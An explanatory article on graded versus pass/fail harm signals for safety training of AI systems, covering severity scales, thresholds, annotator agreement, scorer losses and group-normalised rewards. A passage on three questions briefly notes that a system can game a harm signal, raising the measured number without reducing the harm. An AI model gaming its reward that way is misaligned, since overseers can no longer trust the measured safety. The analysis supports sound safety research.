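# Graded and pass/fail harm signals for training AI systems to avoid violations

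## What graded and pass/fail harm signals are

A harm signal is the number or label that a training process uses to push an AI system away from violations, which are outputs or actions that break a stated rule. A pass/fail label, or binary label, has two values, one for a violation and one for no violation. A graded score has more than two ordered values or runs continuously, say from 0 to 1. Developers use both kinds to train chatbots that must not help with crimes, driving systems that must not leave the road and simulated robots that must keep clear of obstacles.

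The choice matters because violations vary widely in severity. *BingoGuard* (Yin, Laban and colleagues, 2025), which presents a system for moderating text from language models, illustrates this with five answers to someone who asks how to build a bomb. From least to most severe, they are a flat refusal, a discussion of why bombs are illegal, an outline of the general process, a step-by-step guide, and a guide with links to materials and some encouragement. Pass/fail labels split this series at one point and treat all the answers on each side alike, so they lose the order that a graded score keeps.

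### Reward, cost and the scorer

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system takes an action, receives a number (the reward), and changes so that actions with a high reward become more likely. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as the simplest case. The thermostat switches a heater on or off and receives a reward of 1 whenever the room is within 2 degrees of 70°F and 0 otherwise. Over many attempts, it learns to switch the heater sensibly. Training changes the system's policy, which is the rule that picks an action for each situation.

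For a language model, the situation is a prompt and the action is usually the whole reply. No instrument can measure how harmful a reply is, so developers use another model to score it. The scorer may be a classifier that outputs a probability, a reward model trained on human judgements, or a general language model instructed to act as a judge. *Follow the Gradient* (2026), for example, used the language model Qwen 3 8B to grade training documents from 0 (safe) to 5 (highly unsafe).

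Many scorers produce a graded number, which a threshold converts into a label when the developer wants pass/fail. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) ran seven toxicity classifiers on online comments and lists the usual thresholds, 0.6 for some and 0.5 for others. It also tried setting each classifier's threshold so that it flagged the same share of comments as the reference labels do. A comment with the same score can therefore pass under one convention and fail under another.

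Designers can subtract harm from the reward, or they can keep it apart as a cost. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Safety-Gymnasium*, a collection of simulated robot tasks, take the second course. A robot earns reward for reaching goals and incurs cost when it touches a pillar or enters a hazard area. Training looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J^R(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J^C(\pi) \le b,$$

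where $J^R$ is the total reward the policy can expect, $J^C$ the total cost it can expect, and $b$ the limit. Unless $b$ is zero, a policy can incur some cost and still satisfy the constraint.

One training method needs a short explanation in advance, because much recent work on language models relies on it. Group-normalised training samples several replies to the same prompt and judges each against the others. Its common form is GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. The scorer gives each reply a reward $r_i$. The method subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the group's standard deviation:

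$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}.$$

Training makes replies with a positive $A_i$ more likely and replies with a negative $A_i$ less likely. $A_i$ depends only on how a reply's reward compares with the others in its group, so adding 10 to every reward in the group changes nothing. If all the rewards in a group are equal, the model learns nothing from that group, as *Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) points out.

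### Five replies to one request

Suppose a user asks a chatbot how thieves get into locked cars. The chatbot's rule permits an overview of well-known methods but forbids usable instructions. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar rule at OpenAI, which permits only broad overviews in answer to questions about car thieves' strategies. Five possible replies follow, with illustrative numbers. Helpfulness $h$ is how well the reply serves the request. Harm $g$ runs from 0 to 1, and a reply counts as a violation if $g$ is at or above the threshold of 0.5.

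| Reply | Content | Helpfulness $h$ | Harm $g$ | Pass/fail label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Refusal | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| B | General advice | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| C | Detail just short of the line | 0.8 | 0.45 | 0 |
| D | Mild violation: some usable instructions | 0.9 | 0.6 | 1 |
| E | Severe violation: a complete guide | 1.0 | 0.95 | 1 |

Helpfulness and harm rise together here, which is the usual difficulty. A reward made of $h$ alone would favour E.

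The five replies can also form one group for normalisation. If the reward ignores helpfulness and is minus the pass/fail label, the rewards are 0, 0, 0, −1 and −1, with a mean of −0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.49. Replies A, B and C each get $A_i$ = 0.82, and D and E each get −1.22. If the reward is instead minus $g$, the mean is −0.42 and the standard deviation is 0.34, and replies A to E get 1.22, 0.93, −0.09, −0.52 and −1.54. Training then pushes E down about three times as hard as D. It also pushes C down slightly, although C is permitted, because the calculation doesn't use the threshold.

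### Severity, confidence and closeness to the line

A graded score can measure severity (how bad the harm would be), confidence (how probable the scorer thinks it is that the output broke a rule), or how close the output came to breaking one. Without a label, a score of 0.9 could be any of the three.

Google's developer documentation distinguishes severity from confidence. According to Google's *Safety and content filters*, the filters give each response a probability score and a severity score in every category of harm, and either can be high while the other is low. In one sample output, the filter blocked a response as dangerous content with a probability score of 0.95 and a severity score of 0.43. Google's *Safety settings* warns that the Gemini API's filters act on probability alone. In its example, "The robot punched me" may be more likely to count as unsafe than "The robot slashed me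 up", but a reader may well find the second sentence more severe.

Confidence and severity are easy to confuse in practice. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) cautions that scores from two widely used moderation services express the perceived likelihood that language is offensive or harmful, then uses those scores to sort its test material by severity. Yin and colleagues compared moderation models' confidence with severity on responses that human annotators had placed on a severity scale. One well-known model, LlamaGuard3, gave unsafe responses an average probability above 0.9 at every level of severity, so the mild ones looked nearly as bad as the extreme ones. A classifier could reasonably give both D and E a probability of 0.97. Confidence is a rough guide to severity but a poor substitute for it. Among 279 requests with several responses each, LlamaGuard3's probabilities ranked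 the responses differently from their severity for 56 requests (20%), compared with 70 (25%) for another moderator, MD-Judge, and 80 (29%) for BingoGuard itself.

Closeness to the line is easiest to see in driving, where a simulator can measure it. In *RefineDrive*, Sun, Luo and colleagues (2026) compute signed margins for a planned trajectory, such as its clearance from obstacles, and the time at which any violation first occurs. They argue that a pass/fail check can't show how bad an unsafe trajectory is or how much room a safe one leaves. Safe trajectories show how closeness differs from severity. If one car passes a cyclist at two metres and another passes at twenty centimetres, neither does any harm, so severity is zero for both, but the second car nearly hit the cyclist. Closeness can't be measured this directly in text, so it has to come from a written scale with borderline levels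 or from a classifier's probability treated as a distance. Using the probability mixes closeness with the classifier's confidence.

A graded signal can also measure how likely harm is. This differs from a judge's confidence that a rule was broken, since a judge can be quite certain that a piece of advice carries a small risk. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) has judges rate, on separate scales of 1 to 7, how likely a piece of advice is to harm a particular user and how severe that harm would be.

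Some scores combine these meanings by design. Under the instructions in *Follow the Gradient*, the judge assigns points for the "severity and presence" of unsafe content. Yuan and colleagues train OpenAI's models with a safety score between 0 and 1, where 0 goes to violations that are "severe or definitive" and values in between go to borderline violations of low severity. This is defensible as a penalty, since a developer may want to punish a clear violation as heavily as a severe one, but nobody can then recover severity from the score. In the table above, $g$ measures severity past the threshold and closeness to the threshold short of it, and it carries no information about confidence.

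### Graded in value, dense in time

Signals also differ in how often they arrive. Researchers use "dense" both for a signal with many possible values and for one that arrives at every step or sentence instead of once at the end. "Fine-grained" is ambiguous in the same way. Lambert uses it for reward that comes step by step, while Sun and colleagues use it for a score that can take many values but that they compute only once for a whole trajectory.

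Whether a signal is graded is independent of whether it is dense in time. The thermostat's reward is pass/fail but dense, because it is 1 or 0 at every step. So is the reward in CartPole, a standard exercise that Lambert also describes, in which the reward is 1 for each step that a cart keeps a pole upright. The safety score of Yuan and colleagues is graded but given only once, for the finished reply. A moderator who marks a finished reply "safe" or "unsafe" gives a signal that is neither graded nor dense, while a judge model that scores every sentence from 0 to 1 gives one that is both.

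The timing of a signal provides information separate from how finely it is graded. Reply E might open with three harmless sentences and turn into a guide in the fourth, and a single score for the whole reply, however fine, doesn't show where that happened. If an experiment finds that a graded score at every step beats a pass/fail label at the end, it cannot show that grading was what helped, because the timing changed too.

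### What the label discards, and how much of the score is noise

The five labels in the table are 0, 0, 0, 1 and 1. C and D differ in harm by 0.15, but their labels differ by a full unit. D and E have the same label despite a gap of 0.35, as do A and C despite a gap of 0.45. Five distinct and equally likely scores carry log₂ 5 ≈ 2.3 bits of information, whereas the labels, split three to two, carry about 0.97.

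This loss shows up in real records. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, used prompts and responses that people had rated as safe, low, medium or high in severity. The response was less severe than the prompt in 61% of cases, equally severe in 36% and more severe in 3%. If "low" counts as a violation, a pass/fail record is the same whether a high-severity prompt gets a low-severity or a high-severity response.

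Results from training scorers are mixed on whether the lost information is useful. *SafeAtlas-VL* (2026), which trains safety classifiers for images and text, compared several training schemes across 11 combinations of benchmark and task and found that moving from pass/fail to five-level labels brought the largest gain. Yin and colleagues found almost no effect when they added severity levels to their moderator's training. Its average score for detecting harmful responses on public benchmarks was 84.1 with the levels and 84.5 without. This may be partly because severity examples made up less than 5% of the training data.

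Some of the extra detail in a graded score is also error. Human graders disagree about levels. When Yin and colleagues had at least three annotators grade each of 200 responses, agreement was 0.53 on Fleiss' kappa, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. They note that earlier work reports comparable agreement for pass/fail labels, so grading is not obviously noisier. Confidence scores can also be poorly calibrated. *Safety-Flag* (2026) compared the confidence of language models acting as moderators with how often they were right. The average gap ranged from 0.127 for the best model to 0.368 for the worst, so a moderator that reports 90% confidence may be right far less often than that. The model with the smallest gap also missed more harmful content than any other.

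A pass/fail label is also subject to this error, because somebody has to decide which side of the line each output falls on. Suppose a scorer's reading of $g$ is off by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.1. Reply C then reads above 0.5, and wrongly counts as a violation, about 31% of the time. Reply D reads below 0.5 about 16% of the time. Reply E practically never does, because the label's errors are concentrated near the threshold and it is very reliable farther away. The graded score ranks C above D only about 14% of the time, but it has small errors everywhere on the scale, including between two harmless replies whose difference means nothing.

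Anyone choosing between graded and pass/fail signals faces three questions. The first is what margins training produces. The score margin is the gap a scorer puts between two outputs, and the safety margin is the distance the trained system keeps from the line. In the example, this question is whether the chatbot ends up writing replies like B or replies like C. The second is how a system games each kind of signal, improving the measured number without reducing the harm behind it. The third is how to count the remaining violations when one system produces many replies like D and another produces a few like E.

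## Writing the scale: what counts as a violation and how many levels to use

Before training a scorer, developers have to specify what quantity the harm signal grades, how many levels it has, at what threshold a violation begins, and who will apply the labels. A pass/fail label settles only the number of levels, so it isn't much easier to define than a graded score.

### Which quantity to grade

People weigh several things when they judge severity. For *A Framework of Severity for Harmful Content Online*, Scheuerman, Jiang and colleagues (2021) interviewed 52 people, 40 of them experts in fields such as content moderation, law and mental health. Each participant sorted 20 categories of harmful content by severity and explained the order. The researchers found four types of harm (physical, emotional, relational and financial) and eight dimensions that affect how severe a harm is.

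| Dimension | What it grades |
|---|---|
| Perspectives | Whose position the judge considers: the person causing the harm, a viewer or the target |
| Intent | Whether the harm seems deliberate |
| Agency | Whether the person harmed had a choice |
| Experience | What the judge has lived through |
| Scale | How many people the harm affects |
| Urgency | How soon somebody must act |
| Vulnerability | How defenceless the target is, with children and animals at the top |
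| Sphere | Whether the harm happens in public or in private |

Participants mostly agreed on which end of each dimension was worse, except for sphere, where some thought public harm was worse and others thought private harm was. They also disagreed about how much intent should count. Some thought a harmless intention outweighed the impact, particularly in mild cases such as parents' bath-time photographs, while others gave more weight to impact.

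A judge can't assess most of these dimensions from a chatbot's reply alone. Reply E, the complete guide to breaking into cars, reads the same whether the user is a thief, a novelist or an owner who has lost the keys. A scale for replies therefore has to grade something visible in the text, such as how usable the instructions are, or assume something about who is asking. Yin and colleagues take the first approach, with five answers to the same bomb-making request in which only the amount of help increases.

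Microsoft says the severity levels in Azure AI Content Safety measure the consequences of showing the content, but it defines them mostly by the kind of content. In the self-harm category, detailed instructions for suicide are at level 6 and content that glorifies suicide is at level 7. In the violence category, instructions for harming specific people are at level 5 and the promotion of terrorism is at level 6. Training on these levels would penalise praise for violence more than some instructions for it. A developer who worries mainly about practical help for criminals might want the opposite order.

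### A score from 0 to 1 that doesn't measure severity

A continuous score is easy to mistake for a severity score. For example, Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates comments from 0 to 1 for toxicity. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as one so rude or unreasonable that it would probably drive somebody out of the conversation. According to the service's documentation, as quoted by a user in a GitHub discussion, the score is the probability that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic. A score of 0.8 means that 8 out of 10 people would.

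On that definition, the score estimates the share of people who would object, not how strongly they would object. A comment that every reader finds slightly rude should score 1, while a comment that half of readers find horrifying and the other half find harmless should score 0.5.

Jigsaw offers a separate attribute, severe toxicity, for very hateful or aggressive comments. *peRspective* (Votta, 2019), an R package for using the service, gives sample scores. A comment that calls another commenter "just an idiot" scored 0.93 for toxicity and 0.53 for severe toxicity. A comment that calls a piece of writing dumb and childish and swears at its author scored 0.96 and 0.85. The two comments score almost the same on toxicity but differ widely on severe toxicity. Both attributes are probabilities, but severe toxicity sets a higher bar for what counts. A developer could build a severity scale by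 asking a series of pass/fail questions with rising bars and counting how many an output fails.

Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, reviewed 241 papers that use or study Perspective API and doubt that its scores can be interpreted even in the way its documentation describes. Jigsaw normalised the scores against a dataset that was half toxic and half non-toxic, which no real collection of comments resembles. They think the scores don't correspond to severity, prevalence or agreement among annotators. The published definition also required a toxic comment to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but under the annotation scheme either condition was enough.

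Perspective will remain active until 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, and Jigsaw will not offer direct help with migration. After that, nobody will be able to check old scores by rescoring the texts. Scores are already hard to reproduce because Jigsaw has retrained the model without publishing version numbers. When researchers rescored a well-known set of prompts with a later version, about 10,000 prompts moved from toxic to non-toxic and 232 moved the other way, a net fall of 49% in the number of toxic prompts. The same rescoring changed the ranking of 37 language models on a toxicity benchmark. A developer who used Perspective with the same threshold to train two chatbots a year apart could therefore have trained them to follow different rules.

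Hartmann and colleagues list ten requirements for a successor, and several apply to any harm scale. The people who run it should record which version produced each score, state what the tool measures and where it doesn't apply, let it take information about the speaker and the conversation as input, and publish the labelling instructions.

An answer in Microsoft's *OpenAI Content Filtering Low/Medium/High vs. Moderations API* explains that OpenAI's moderation scores express the model's confidence that a text breaks a policy, and warns against reading them as probabilities. A 0.9 from OpenAI, a 0.9 from Perspective and a level 6 from Microsoft measure three different things.

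### How many levels

Microsoft grades text in four categories (hate and fairness, sexual content, violence, and self-harm) on a scale from 0 to 7. Customers can ask for a shorter scale, which merges neighbouring levels in pairs and returns 0, 2, 4 or 6. Microsoft grades images without text only on the shorter scale. It also names the four levels of that scale, and its filters for language models use those names.

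| Full scale | Merged value | Name | Meaning | Default filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1 | 0 | Safe | No harmful material detected | Never blocks |
| 2–3 | 2 | Low | Mild material, such as prejudiced views, mild depictions in fiction or personal experiences | Does not block |
| 4–5 | 4 | Medium | Moderate material, such as graphic depictions, bullying or content that promotes harmful acts | Blocks |
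| 6–7 | 6 | High | Severe material, such as extremist content, explicit depictions or content that endorses serious harm | Blocks |

Merging levels changes the gaps between them as well as their number. On the full scale, levels 4, 5 and 6 are one point apart. On the short scale, 4 and 5 have the same value and 6 is two points higher. A penalty equal to the merged value would therefore be the same for levels 4 and 5 and would double the difference between 5 and 6.

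Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, use fewer levels and more categories. Their dataset contains 265,000 pairs of a question and a language model's answer, which annotators labelled as safe or unsafe and sorted into 19 categories of harm, among them insults, copyright, cybercrime, human trafficking and animal abuse. Each unsafe pair also has one of three severity levels, which combine the size of the harm with the response it would require:

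- Minor harm causes slight personal discomfort or a small, limited effect on society, and breaks no law. Simple personal measures are enough to deal with it.
- Moderate harm may cause noticeable damage to individuals, or even death, and possibly breaks the law. It requires a government or professional agency to step in.
- Severe harm strikes groups and may involve mass casualties, large economic losses or environmental damage. Recovery takes national or international resources.

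Not every category uses all three. Copyright has no severe level, and human trafficking has no minor one.

Because these levels cover such an enormous range, they can't separate replies to the same request very well. Replies D and E both help someone get into a car. A scale that runs from personal discomfort to national emergency would probably put them at the same level, although E is a complete guide and D only a partial one. This happens in one of the dataset's own examples, where two answers tell a user how to steal classified information from a government database. Both are labeled "severe", but annotators judged one less harmful than the other.

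Ji and colleagues foresaw such cases and told annotators in their guidelines that two pairs at the same level can still differ in safety, and that they should normally choose the safer one. The dataset therefore includes 166,800 comparisons between answers to the same question. Comparisons capture fine differences without the need to define more levels, but they only rank the answers. They don't show how far apart two answers are or whether either is acceptable.

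Extra levels also have to be possible to tell apart in practice. Ji and colleagues trained a moderation model on their labels, and it was 93% accurate at separating safe from unsafe pairs and 85% accurate on severity. Its F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one number (1 is best), was 0.81 for moderate harm, 0.67 for severe harm and 0.49 for minor harm. The severity labels were therefore least reliable at the level closest to safe, where a developer would need them to distinguish a small violation from none.

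No study here identifies a best number of levels. SafeAtlas-VL uses five, and OpenAI has used four for rating harm. It is reasonable to keep a level only if labellers can tell it from its neighbours and the developer intends to treat it differently in training. If levels 6 and 7 will carry the same penalty, separating them adds labelling work without benefiting training.

### Why level 4 is not twice level 2

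Severity levels form an ordinal scale, so they rank violations without measuring how much worse one is than another. Level 4 is worse than level 2, but not necessarily twice as bad, and the step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 6 to 7. Training averages rewards over many outputs, which only makes sense if equal gaps represent equal differences in severity, as they do on an interval scale such as temperature in Celsius. Using the level number as a penalty therefore assumes that the levels are evenly spaced, an assumption the labellers never made.

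*Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) provides some evidence about how people would space harms if they could choose the numbers themselves. It surveyed 1,696 people in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content, with each person rating 33. Participants wrote down how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. They also rated how upsetting it was on a five-point scale.

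With free numbers, severity grew exponentially from the mildest type of content to the worst in all eight countries. The fitted curve for the United States is

$$y = 28{,}545\,e^{0.029x},$$

where $x$ is the content's rank from least to most severe, so severity doubles about every 24 ranks. The five-point ratings grew almost in a straight line. In the United States, imagery of child exploitation was almost 15 times as severe as engagement abuse (such as clickbait) when people chose their own numbers, but only 1.88 times as severe on the five-point scale.

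The figure of 1.88 depends partly on how the researchers numbered the options. It is an average of 4.68 divided by an average of 2.48, on options numbered 1 to 5. Numbering the same options 0 to 4 would have given a ratio of 2.49. The figure of 15 also depends on the researchers' choices, in this case how they capped extreme answers and rescaled each person's numbers, and a fine measures something different from how upset a person feels. Still, the results make equal spacing hard to defend as a neutral default, because it probably understates the worst harms.

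The spacing between penalties can change which behaviour training favours, even if the penalties keep the labellers' order. Suppose replies A to E have levels 0 to 4. One chatbot always gives D, a mild violation at level 3. Another gives B half the time and E, the complete guide, the other half. If the penalty equals the level, the first chatbot has an average penalty of 3 and the second an average of 2.5, so training favours the second. If the penalties are instead 0, 1, 4, 16 and 64, the averages are 16 and 32.5, so training favours the first.

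Steeper penalties aren't always safer, however. In group-normalised training with one of each reply in the group, the evenly spaced penalties give D a score of −0.71, so training makes it less likely. The steep ones give D a score of +0.04, because reply E lowers the average so much that D is slightly above it. Training then makes D, a violation, very slightly more likely.

A pass/fail label doesn't escape the problem, since it also fixes the spacing, with the whole gap at the threshold.

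### Where the threshold sits

By default, Microsoft's filters block content of medium severity or higher in all four categories, in both users' prompts and models' replies. On the full scale, the cutoff falls between levels 3 and 4. Customers can move it. Microsoft labels the "high" setting the most restrictive, but that setting flags only the most severe content and so blocks the least.

Ji and colleagues classify each pair as safe or unsafe before grading severity. A pair counts as safe only if it carries no risk in any of the 19 categories, and only unsafe pairs receive a severity level. *White Paper -- Objectionable Online Content* (2021) also recommends labelling the presence or absence of objectionable content first and severity in a later round, even though it treats severity as continuous. This order makes annotators decide directly whether an output breaks the rule. If annotators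 grade severity first and the developer chooses a threshold afterwards, the developer can move the threshold without paying for new labels.

The PKU-SafeRLHF levels grade only violations, so the permitted replies A, B and C would all have the same label, and a system could learn to write replies like C without any penalty. Microsoft's scale has four levels below its default threshold, which could in principle separate B from C.

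But levels below the threshold are useful only if they measure closeness to a violation, and Microsoft's sometimes don't. In the hate category, level 2 includes positive descriptions of identity groups and content that protects them. A developer who rewarded a chatbot for keeping its score as low as possible would discourage supportive remarks about minorities along with borderline insults. With such a scale, it would be safer to apply no penalty below the threshold or to rewrite the lower levels first.

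Moving the threshold also can't fix a score that measures the wrong thing. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test of Perspective on tweets by members of the US Congress, which human coders had labelled for political incivility. Perspective measured toxicity, which is a different concept, and its best F1 score at any threshold was 0.33.

### Who labels, and how far they agree

People disagree about harm often enough that ratings depend on who does the labelling. In *Designing Toxic Content Classification for a Diversity of Perspectives* (2021), participants rated 53% of a set of comments as not toxic, 39% as slightly or moderately toxic and 8% as very or extremely toxic. They disagreed in some way about 85% of the comments. Their disagreements included whether they would be comfortable seeing a comment on any platform at all, as well as how toxic it was.

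Judgments of severity also vary by country. Jiang and colleagues found that countries largely agreed about the most and least severe types of content but disagreed about those in the middle. The rank of marijuana sales varied most, with a standard deviation of almost 16 places out of 66, while engagement abuse, at the bottom of the ranking, varied by less than half a place. Many pass/fail thresholds lie in the middle of the range, so labellers from two countries who disagree about severity can give the same output opposite labels.

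Ji and colleagues had found large inconsistencies between annotators in earlier projects, even after extensive training. To make labels more consistent, they had GPT-4 suggest a label and an analysis for each pair, which the annotators then used to reach their own judgement. Agreement between different kinds of labeller ranged from 82.3%, for GPT-4 and crowdworkers, to 88.2%, for the project manager and the researchers.

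These figures are encouraging but hard to interpret. The annotators had seen GPT-4's suggestions, which may have made them agree with it and with one another more than they would have without them. Ji and colleagues also don't report separate figures for the safe/unsafe label and the severity level.

The evidence does not settle whether people agree more on pass/fail labels or on graded ones. Raw percentage agreement favours pass/fail. Two labellers who choose at random agree half the time with two equally likely labels and a quarter of the time with four. Merging levels into pass/fail can also never lower the percentage, because two people who choose the same level fall on the same side of any threshold. Measures that correct for chance, such as kappa, can rise or fall when levels are merged. Yin and colleagues noted similar kappa values for the two kinds of label, but those values came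 from different people labelling different texts. A fair test would have the same people label the same outputs both ways.

Such a test should also count the size of each disagreement. If one labeller puts reply C at level 2 and another puts it at level 3, they differ by one level, and their labels average to a usable 2.5. With a pass/fail threshold at level 3, the same two people give opposite labels. They would also give opposite labels if the first had chosen level 0, so the pass/fail record doesn't show how far apart they are.

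Hartmann and colleagues would keep this disagreement in the data. They want scores to reflect how much people agree, and records of which groups of annotators differ. A developer could follow them by storing the level each labeller chose, then using the average as the severity score and the spread as a warning that the case is contested. If six out of ten labellers call reply D a violation, a majority vote gives a score of 1, while the share of labellers who call it a violation gives 0.6. The share is a graded score, but like Perspective's score it measures agreement, so the developer still needs the levels to know how bad D is.

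## Training the scorer and the margins it learns

Developers train a scorer by minimising a loss, a number that is higher when the scorer's outputs fit the labels less well. The loss determines the score margins, such as the gap between the scores of replies D and E, or between reply C's score and the threshold, so two scorers trained on the same labels can learn very different margins if their losses differ.

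### Pass/fail labels and saturation

A pass/fail scorer computes a raw number for each output, called a logit, and turns it into a probability with the sigmoid function, $\sigma(f) = 1/(1+e^{-f})$. A logit of 0 gives a probability of 0.5. The standard loss for pass/fail labels is binary cross-entropy:

$$L = -\left[s \log \sigma(f) + (1-s)\log(1-\sigma(f))\right],$$

where $f$ is the logit and $s$ is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise.

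For a violation, training pushes the logit up with a force of $1-\sigma(f)$, which is 0.5 at a logit of 0, 0.007 at a logit of 5 and 0.0003 at a logit of 8. The push shrinks but never reverses, so the logit of an undisputed violation has no final value. The loss has no term that compares D with E, so if E ends up with the higher logit, it is because E was easier for the scorer to recognise. The loss is lowest at a finite logit only when labellers disagree. If six out of ten call D a violation, that minimum is at a probability of 0.6, or a logit of 0.41.

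Suppose the scorer gives D a logit of 5 and E a logit of 8. Their probabilities are 0.993 and 0.9997. If the reward is minus the probability, E costs only 0.006 more than D, while D costs 0.987 more than a permitted reply with a logit of −5. This is saturation. The score is continuous, but for clear cases it works almost like a pass/fail label. (Group-normalised training can enlarge such small gaps again, which a later section covers.)

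Using the logit as the penalty restores a gap of 3 between D and E. But a logit is the logarithm of the odds, so this gap means only that the scorer puts the odds of a violation about 20 times higher for E. It measures how confident the scorer is that a violation occurred rather than how severe the violation is. A crude insult could easily get a logit of 8 and a euphemistic guide to stealing cars a logit of 5, and training would then punish the insult more.

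In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a chatbot with a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. When they replaced the cost model with the logits of a safety classifier, training reduced harm much less.

### Ordered levels

If the labels are levels, the scorer can learn one number $r$ for each output along with a series of rising thresholds $\beta_1 < \beta_2 < \dots$ that divide the number line into levels. The probability that an output is above level $k$ is

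$$P(\text{level} > k) = \sigma(r - \beta_k).$$

The cumulative ordinal loss is the average binary cross-entropy over all the thresholds between levels. Five levels need four thresholds, so each label converts to four pass/fail labels, one for each threshold. Rating a level 5 output as level 4 gets one of these wrong, and rating it as level 1 gets all four wrong.

A graded scorer learns different margins from a pass/fail scorer. Suppose replies A to E have levels 1 to 5, and the thresholds are fixed at −3, −1, 1 and 3. The loss for D is lowest at $r$ = 2.1, because the third threshold pushes D up and the fourth pushes it down. The loss for C is lowest at 0, and for B at −2.1. A and E still have no final value, because every threshold pushes A down and E up.

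*SafeAtlas-VL* uses a soft version that fixes the ends too. It spreads each label over the neighbouring levels, so a label of 5 becomes about 69% level 5, 29% level 4 and 2% level 3. In the example, D then settles at about 2 and E at about 4. The final score is 100 times the average of the four probabilities, so D scores about 74 and E about 92.

This score also saturates, though more slowly. With the same thresholds, values of 5 and 8 for $r$ give scores of 96.5 and 99.8, a gap of 3.3 points out of 100, compared with 0.6 for the pass/fail probability. The score also treats the five levels as evenly spaced.

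### The SafeAtlas comparison

SafeAtlas trained the same models, at three sizes, under five schemes. It tested them on 11 combinations of benchmark and task, all of which required a final pass/fail answer.

| Training scheme | Average F1 (out of 100), range over three model sizes |
|---|---|
| Pass/fail labels | 67.8–68.3 |
| Five levels, model names a level | 77.9–78.7 |
| Five levels, score computed from the probabilities of the level names | 79.6–80.9 |
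| Hard ordinal loss | 79.8–80.9 |
| Soft ordinal loss | 80.4–81.2 |

Five-level labels account for about 10 points of the improvement, while the choice among the three continuous schemes accounts for less than 1 point. A developer with good level labels may therefore not need a special loss.

The 10 points are less convincing than they look, because the pass/fail scheme discarded every training example from the three middle levels, leaving only clearly safe and clearly unsafe material. The other schemes also included the borderline cases. A fairer baseline would have kept all the examples and split them at one threshold. The continuous schemes also had a second, smaller advantage. SafeAtlas chose a separate cutoff for each benchmark, from 20 to 65 on its scale, and a model that outputs only a level leaves much less room for such adjustment.

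The levels for requests and responses measure confidence that an item is unsafe, so they don't measure severity either. SafeAtlas ran three judge models on each item. One can answer safe, controversial or unsafe, and the other two answer safe or unsafe, which gives 12 combinations. SafeAtlas grouped these into five levels by how often items with each combination were unsafe in two existing datasets. For responses, the rates from the lowest level to the highest were 6.6%, 29.8%, 48.5%, 76.9% and 96.6%. An item that all three judges call unsafe is at the top level even if it is only mildly harmful. The experiment therefore shows that training on graded confidence can help a scorer find violations.

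SafeAtlas also checked the scores against human judgements. Five annotators compared 600 pairs of items and, for each pair, chose the riskier item or called the two equal. The most common answer counted as the human judgement. The last two columns below are calculated from the agreement rates SafeAtlas reports.

| Gap between the two scores | People agreed with the order | People saw no difference | People chose the opposite order |
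|---|---|---|---|
| Under 5 | 34.4% | 37.5% | 28.1% |
| 5 to 15 | 52.5% | 27.8% | 19.7% |
| 15 to 30 | 86.8% | 5.5% | 7.7% |
| 30 to 50 | 90.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| 50 or more | 96.6% | 0.7% | 2.7% |

For gaps under 5 points, the score was barely better than chance, even when people did see a difference. Rewarding a chatbot for lowering its score from 74 to 71 would mostly reward noise. Gaps of 15 points or more are much more reliable. But many of the widest gaps probably separate a harmless item from a harmful one, so the 96.6% doesn't show that the score can rank two violations by severity.

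### Comparisons between two outputs

The usual way to learn from comparisons, such as those in PKU-SafeRLHF, is the Bradley-Terry model, which turns the gap between two scores into the probability that one reply beats the other. For a cost $C$ that rises with harm, the loss is

$$L = -\log \sigma\left(C(y_{\text{worse}}) - C(y_{\text{better}})\right).$$

This loss depends only on the gaps between costs, so adding 10 to every cost doesn't change it, and no particular cost marks the threshold. The size of each gap depends on how consistently annotators choose. If 75% of them say E is worse than D, the best gap is 1.1, and if 90% say so, it is 2.2. If everyone agrees, a larger gap always lowers the loss, even if E is only slightly worse.

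Annotators can also say how much better one reply is, and developers have tried several ways of using those ratings. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, describe the main ones. For Llama 2, a language model from 2023, Meta subtracted a margin from the gap inside the loss, and the margin grew with the rating:

$$L = -\log \sigma(\text{gap} - m).$$

With a margin of $m$ = 3, training widens a score gap of 3 as strongly as the ordinary loss widens a gap of 0. If 90% of annotators agree on the order, the gap that minimises the loss rises from 2.2 to about 5.1. Direct preference optimisation trains the chatbot itself on comparisons, without a separate scorer, and a 2024 variant of it adds a similar margin.

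Another approach multiplies the loss by 3, 2 or 1 according to the rating. This speeds up training on strong preferences, but it doesn't change the gap at which a given pair settles. Developers have also converted ratings into probabilities, which gives every pair a definite target.

| Rating | Llama 2's margin $m$ | Example probability | Gap that fits the probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Significantly better | 3 | 0.95 | 2.9 |
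| Better | 2 | 0.85 | 1.7 |
| Slightly better | 1 | 0.75 | 1.1 |
| Negligibly better | 0 | 0.65 | 0.6 |

Afsharrad and colleagues object that developers pick all these numbers by hand, with no model of how people choose a rating, and have to pick them again whenever the rating scale changes. They instead apply the ordinal method to the gap between two replies' scores, so the scorer learns from the data how wide a gap corresponds to "slightly better" or "significantly better". On pairs it had not seen, its predicted rating was within one level of the annotators' about 85% of the time.

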